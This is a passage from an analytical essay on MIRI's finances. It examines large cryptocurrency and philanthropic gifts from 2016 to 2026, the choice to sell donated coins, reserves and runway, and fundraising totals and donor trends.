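| Anonymous investor, MKR, 2021 | $15,592,829 | All sold after receipt |
| Buterin, Ether, 2021 | $4,378,159 | Nothing |

According to its tax data, MIRI ended 2021 with $17.2 million in cash, $12.0 million in publicly traded securities, and less than $400,000 in other assets. Unless it classed Ether as a publicly traded security, it had sold nearly all the Ether from Buterin's second gift by then. MIRI also recorded a net loss of $495,133 on asset sales that year. The loss may have come from selling the Ether after its price fell, but it could just as well have come from selling the MKR or ordinary shares.

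In hindsight, there is a case for holding donated cryptocurrency rather than selling it. McCaleb's XRP gained value within months. In the 2018 WeTrust campaign, MIRI's supporters gave 147.751 Ether, and the total including matching funds was worth a little over $31,000. At the Ether price of Buterin's May 2021 gift, the supporters' Ether alone would have been worth about $616,000. The MKR might also have seemed worth holding, since MIRI couldn't spend most of the money for years.

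MIRI pays its staff in dollars. If it had kept the MKR and the price had halved, it would have lost $7.8 million, more than a year's spending. If the price had doubled, it would have gained $15.6 million, but for a small charity that gain would probably have helped less than the loss would have hurt. MIRI's cryptocurrency donors also tend to give less when prices are low, so its coins would have lost value just when it needed them to replace donations.

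A donor who expects a currency to rise can also keep it and give more later, without MIRI sharing the risk. MIRI was therefore sensible to sell the MKR straight away, whatever the price did afterwards. Keeping much of McCaleb's XRP is harder to defend, even though the early sales went well, because MIRI risked part of its largest gift on a currency that Muehlhauser himself called volatile.

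## What the gifts did to MIRI's runway and fundraising

Until 2020, MIRI used its large gifts mostly to grow. Its reserves more than tripled between 2016 and the start of 2020, but its planned spending grew about as fast, so its runway stayed between 14 and 18 months. The gifts of 2020 and 2021 made it more financially secure instead, because by then it was scaling back its research. MIRI's income became erratic, and its ordinary donors gave less in 2018 and 2019, but the public figures don't show that the large gifts caused that decline.

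### Reserves and runway

In September 2016, two weeks after announcing its first Open Philanthropy grant, MIRI (2016) reported a runway of about 14 months. Later posts give comparable figures:

| Date | Stated runway | Planned yearly budget | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | About 14 months | $2–2.2M | $2.3–2.6M |
| November 2018 | About 1.5 years | $4.8M | About $7.2M |
| Start of 2020 | 1.2–1.4 years | $6.8M | $8.2–9.5M |
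| End of 2024 | Just over 2 years | $6.5–7M | $16M |

The $16 million reserve figure comes from MIRI, and the other reserve figures are calculated by multiplying its runway by its budget. At the 2016 budget, the November 2018 reserves would have lasted more than three years, so MIRI could have become much more financially secure if it had stayed small.

MIRI's rule of thumb, which favoured growth, was to raise enough each year to pay for the next (MIRI, 2018). Suppose a charity starts the year with $4 million in the bank, enough for that year's budget. It spends the $4 million, raises $6 million for the following year, and ends with larger reserves but the same one-year runway. Any reserves beyond one year's budget stay the same in dollars but last for less time as the budget grows.

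MIRI also raised its runway target from 1 year to 1.5 years in December 2017, because the organisation had grown (MIRI, 2017), and by 2024 it was aiming for at least two years. At the $8 million a year that MIRI planned to spend in 2026, an extra six months of runway costs $4 million, which is more than any of its fundraisers has brought in.

### What the 2017 surplus paid for

In late 2016, a lack of money was slowing MIRI's hiring. It had more candidates for three-month research trials than it could afford, and estimated that another $75,000 a year would pay for one more trial over the next 18 months.

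A year later, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff by the end of 2019. It left large surprise gifts out of its income estimates because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". The highest of its three fundraising targets was $1.25 million, and it raised twice that.

MIRI said the extra money let it run more of its free workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, eight of them in 2018, and a larger summer internship programme. It also paid more to attract senior technical staff and gave raises to some existing employees who had asked for low salaries to save it money. It could look for new offices with less concern about price and spend more on renovating them. As a result, it spent about $3.5 million in 2018, the amount it had forecast for 2019.

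All of this was consistent with the rule about windfalls, which applied to money MIRI hadn't received yet. But MIRI put part of a one-time surplus into costs that would recur every year, and it is much harder for a charity to cut salaries or move out of an office than to cancel a workshop. MIRI warned that it couldn't promise to use another surplus as effectively.

Its spending then exceeded its forecasts for two more years:

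| Year | Forecast | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.83M | $1.73M |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5M | $2.1M |
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.5M |
| 2019 | $4.8M | About $6M |
| 2020 | $6.8M | $7.7M |

The forecasts for 2018 to 2020 are MIRI's central estimates. In 2019 and 2020 it also spent more than the top of its forecast range, which it could afford because more large gifts arrived. In December 2017, MIRI calculated that with only its reserves and the next Open Philanthropy payment, it would have about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. By November 2018 it had twice that, even with a larger budget and after a year of higher spending.

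Hiring took longer. By November 2018 MIRI had only two more research staff than a year earlier, although its spending had risen by two thirds. The workshops had produced one full-time researcher and around ten promising candidates. By December 2019 the increase was eight, and MIRI (2019) expected a research team of 20 by February, compared with seven technical researchers in September 2016.

So the large gifts paid for the growth that MIRI had promised its donors. Soares reported in the same December 2019 post that research progress had been slower than he expected, though he remained optimistic. MIRI began to scale the work back about a year later.

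### The fundraisers of 2016 to 2019

MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser raised about $589,000 from some 250 donors, $160,000 short of its target. MIRI had replaced its usual summer and winter drives with a single autumn drive, and its best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to give. It also considered that support might be declining significantly, but the evidence in its donor database weakly supported the first explanation.

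MIRI said that if donors closed the gap in November and December, it would conclude that support was fairly stable and that it could hire with more confidence. Donors closed it by 22 December. This was an imperfect test of stability because MIRI had published the shortfall and asked people to make it up, so some donors may have responded to the appeal rather than given what they had already planned to give.

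MIRI's later comparison of 2016 with 2017 implies that it raised about $1.7–1.8 million in 2016 in addition to the Open Philanthropy grant, compared with total revenue of about $1.6 million in 2015. One gift of $300,000 accounts for the increase, so the rest of its income was roughly level or slightly lower. The grant therefore put off few donors, if any, that year.

The next fundraiser opened within weeks of the announcement of Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant, and it broke MIRI's record. After that the totals fell quickly, from $2.5 million in 2017 to about $950,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. Most of this decline came from cryptocurrency and matching money:

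| Fundraiser | Total | Cryptocurrency | Poker players' match | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.50M | $1.65M, including the match | Paid in bitcoin | $0.85M |
| 2018 | $0.95M | $0.06M | $0.23M | $0.67M |
| 2019 | $0.60M | Not stated | None | At most $0.60M |

These amounts are based on MIRI's own percentages for cryptocurrency. The total fell by 76% in two years, while the last column fell by about 30%, or somewhat more if the 2019 total includes much cryptocurrency. Most of the decline in the last column happened between 2017 and 2018. The number of donors fell only from 358 to 348 in that year, so the typical gift must have become smaller.

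MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists many possible causes of that year's disappointing result, but MIRI does not claim to know how much each one mattered. The first is the low price of Ether, and some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for it to rise. The low price explains the drop after 2017 very well but little of the drop from 2018 to 2019, because cryptocurrency holders had given only about $57,000 in 2018 and could not have reduced their gifts by more than that.

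The loss of matching offers explains more. MIRI took part in three matching campaigns in 2018 and one in 2019. The poker players' match alone was worth $229,000, almost two thirds of the fall between the two years. MIRI also received no gift above $100,000 in the 2019 drive. It noted that one to four large donors usually have a strong effect on the total, and that many of them give once or irregularly. Buterin and Calderon together gave 45% of the 2017 total, and MIRI's donor list shows no other gift from Calderon.

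Several donors gave a different reason, which was MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping most of its new research unpublished by default. Some supporters disagreed with the policy or felt that they could no longer judge the work. This reason is partly connected to the large gifts, because a charity that depended on small donations would have found it harder to stop showing donors its results.

MIRI also mentioned that changes to American tax law had led some people to alter the size and timing of their gifts, and that some supporters had left well-paid jobs to work on the problem directly. It had advised donors in earlier years to give sooner rather than later, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 instead of 2019.

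Only one item on the list comes close to the idea that large gifts displaced small ones. MIRI thought some donors might believe it had grown so much that another dollar would achieve less. In 2017 it had argued the opposite, that its ability to use money grew in proportion to the number of researchers it could add, and that it didn't expect to run out of important work for them. If so, a million dollars from an Ethereum investor doesn't make a $1,000 gift less valuable. But if good researchers are hard to find, the million may pay for everyone MIRI can hire, and the $1,000 goes into the bank. MIRI's slow hiring in 2018 gave donors some reason to suspect this, although recruitment improved the following year.

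In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI wrote that, because of its longer runway, that year "may be a better year than usual" for long-time supporters to consider other projects. It added that it knew of no better use for the money than MIRI. Donations that went elsewhere would reduce the income in MIRI's accounts, but the money might have done more good at a group without an Open Philanthropy grant.

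MIRI had also come to depend less on its fundraisers. They brought in about 60% of its revenue in 2015. In 2018, MIRI received $4.3 million before its December fundraiser began, so the fundraiser supplied less than a fifth of the year's income.

### Six years without a fundraiser

MIRI held no fundraiser between the end of 2019 and December 2025. It planned one for 2024 and then decided it didn't need the money. In a funding update that year, MIRI attributed the gap to the support it had received in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research ambitions.

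The gifts added more to MIRI's runway than its spending cuts did. The three biggest gifts of those two years came to $27.7 million, and MIRI spent between $23 million and $26 million from 2021 to 2024. Had it kept spending $7.7 million a year, as in 2020, it would have spent another $5–8 million over the four years. It would then have ended 2024 with $8–11 million instead of $16 million, which is less than a year and a half of runway at that rate. Without the cuts, MIRI would therefore probably have needed a fundraiser in 2024. The cuts saved even more compared with MIRI's 2019 plan to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021.

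Investment returns also helped MIRI's runway. MIRI kept most of its reserves in American and foreign shares and bonds. It had expected to fall below two years of runway in 2024 until the markets did well and its expenses were low.

MIRI lost confidence in its main research programme, spent a couple of years reconsidering its strategy, and then hired people for quite different work, all without having to ask the public for money. This is the best evidence that large gifts made it more secure. An organisation with a year's reserves might have had to persuade donors to support a plan it no longer believed in, or lay people off before it had a new one.

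The disadvantage was that MIRI no longer knew who would support it. In 2024 it wrote that it couldn't tell how many of its 2019 alignment research donors would also fund communications and policy work, and it asked for donations partly to find out. A reader commenting on the EA Forum copy of the update complained that it contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that it was light on details and said donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal in 2025.

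### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026

By the end of 2025 MIRI was fundraising again, with a target of $6 million. MIRI (2025) expected to have $10 million left after spending about $7.1 million that year. That was $6 million less than the $16 million it would need for two years of reserves at its median 2026 budget of $8 million. It said it didn't know whether it would hire one or two more communications staff or many more, partly because of funding constraints.

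The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million. By 24 December, donors had given $514,853, less than a third of what MIRI needed to receive the full match. They gave another $1.29 million in the last week of the year. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, and gifts it processed later brought the figure to $1.8 million. With the match, the total was $3.4 million, or 57% of the target.

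The 2025 fundraiser was MIRI's largest only if the match is counted. Without it, donors gave more in 2017. But Buterin and Calderon gave $1.13 million of the 2017 money, and everyone else gave about $1.1 million, so the 2025 drive may have shown broader support. MIRI hasn't published the largest individual gifts of 2025, so outsiders can't subtract them from that year's total as well.

About 350 people gave in 2025, close to the numbers in 2017 and 2018. MIRI counted 155 of them as returning donors, who gave 62% of the money, or about $1.1 million. That is nearly twice what the entire 2019 fundraiser raised. If the large gifts of 2020 and 2021 had convinced MIRI's old supporters that it would never need their money again, many had evidently changed their minds. They may also have given more because far more people were worried about AI by then and MIRI had just published a bestselling book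 on the subject.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million specifically to complete the fundraising goal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Added to the forecast for the end of 2025, the gifts change the runway like this:

| | Reserves | Runway at $8M a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the fundraiser | $10.0M | 1.25 years |
| After the fundraiser and match | $13.4M | 1.7 years |
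| After the anonymous gift | $16.3M | 2.0 years |
| After Moskovitz's gift | $26.3M | 3.3 years |

MIRI wrote that it had "roughly tripled" its reserves. This slightly overstates the increase, since its forecast implies about 2.6 times, before subtracting anything MIRI spent in 2026. MIRI said the money would let it hire with much more confidence. If its spending grows to $10 million a year, the upper end of its projections, $26.3 million would last about 2.6 years.

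MIRI had also expected to spend a lot of time in 2026 raising money, and no longer had to. The two large donors of 2025 and 2026 whose terms MIRI described didn't discourage small gifts in any obvious way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid in response to other people's donations, and the anonymous donor gave because those donations weren't enough.

### What donor records could settle

The totals combine gifts from a few very rich people with those from several hundred ordinary supporters. Separating them would require anonymized records of each donor's gifts by year. If large gifts displaced small ones, people who had regularly given modest sums before September 2016 should have given less soon after the large gifts were announced, whether or not they owned cryptocurrency. If the changes came mainly from chance and the price of Ether, most of those people should have kept giving about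 as much as before.

MIRI's public donor list doesn't show how the gifts affected its runway or fundraising, because it gives one total per donor for all years and covers only those who have given at least $5,000 and agreed to be named. More than half of these donors are listed as past contributors, meaning that they gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026. This may reflect less fundraising rather than a large loss of support, since MIRI ran only one fundraiser in those five years and people often stop giving to a charity that stops asking.

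Even complete records from MIRI wouldn't account for the tax changes or for donors moving into direct work, both of which affected other charities too. Comparing MIRI with similar organisations that received no large grants would help with those. MIRI would also have to ask its lapsed donors where their money went instead, because its database can't distinguish donors who lost interest from those who decided that another group needed the money more.
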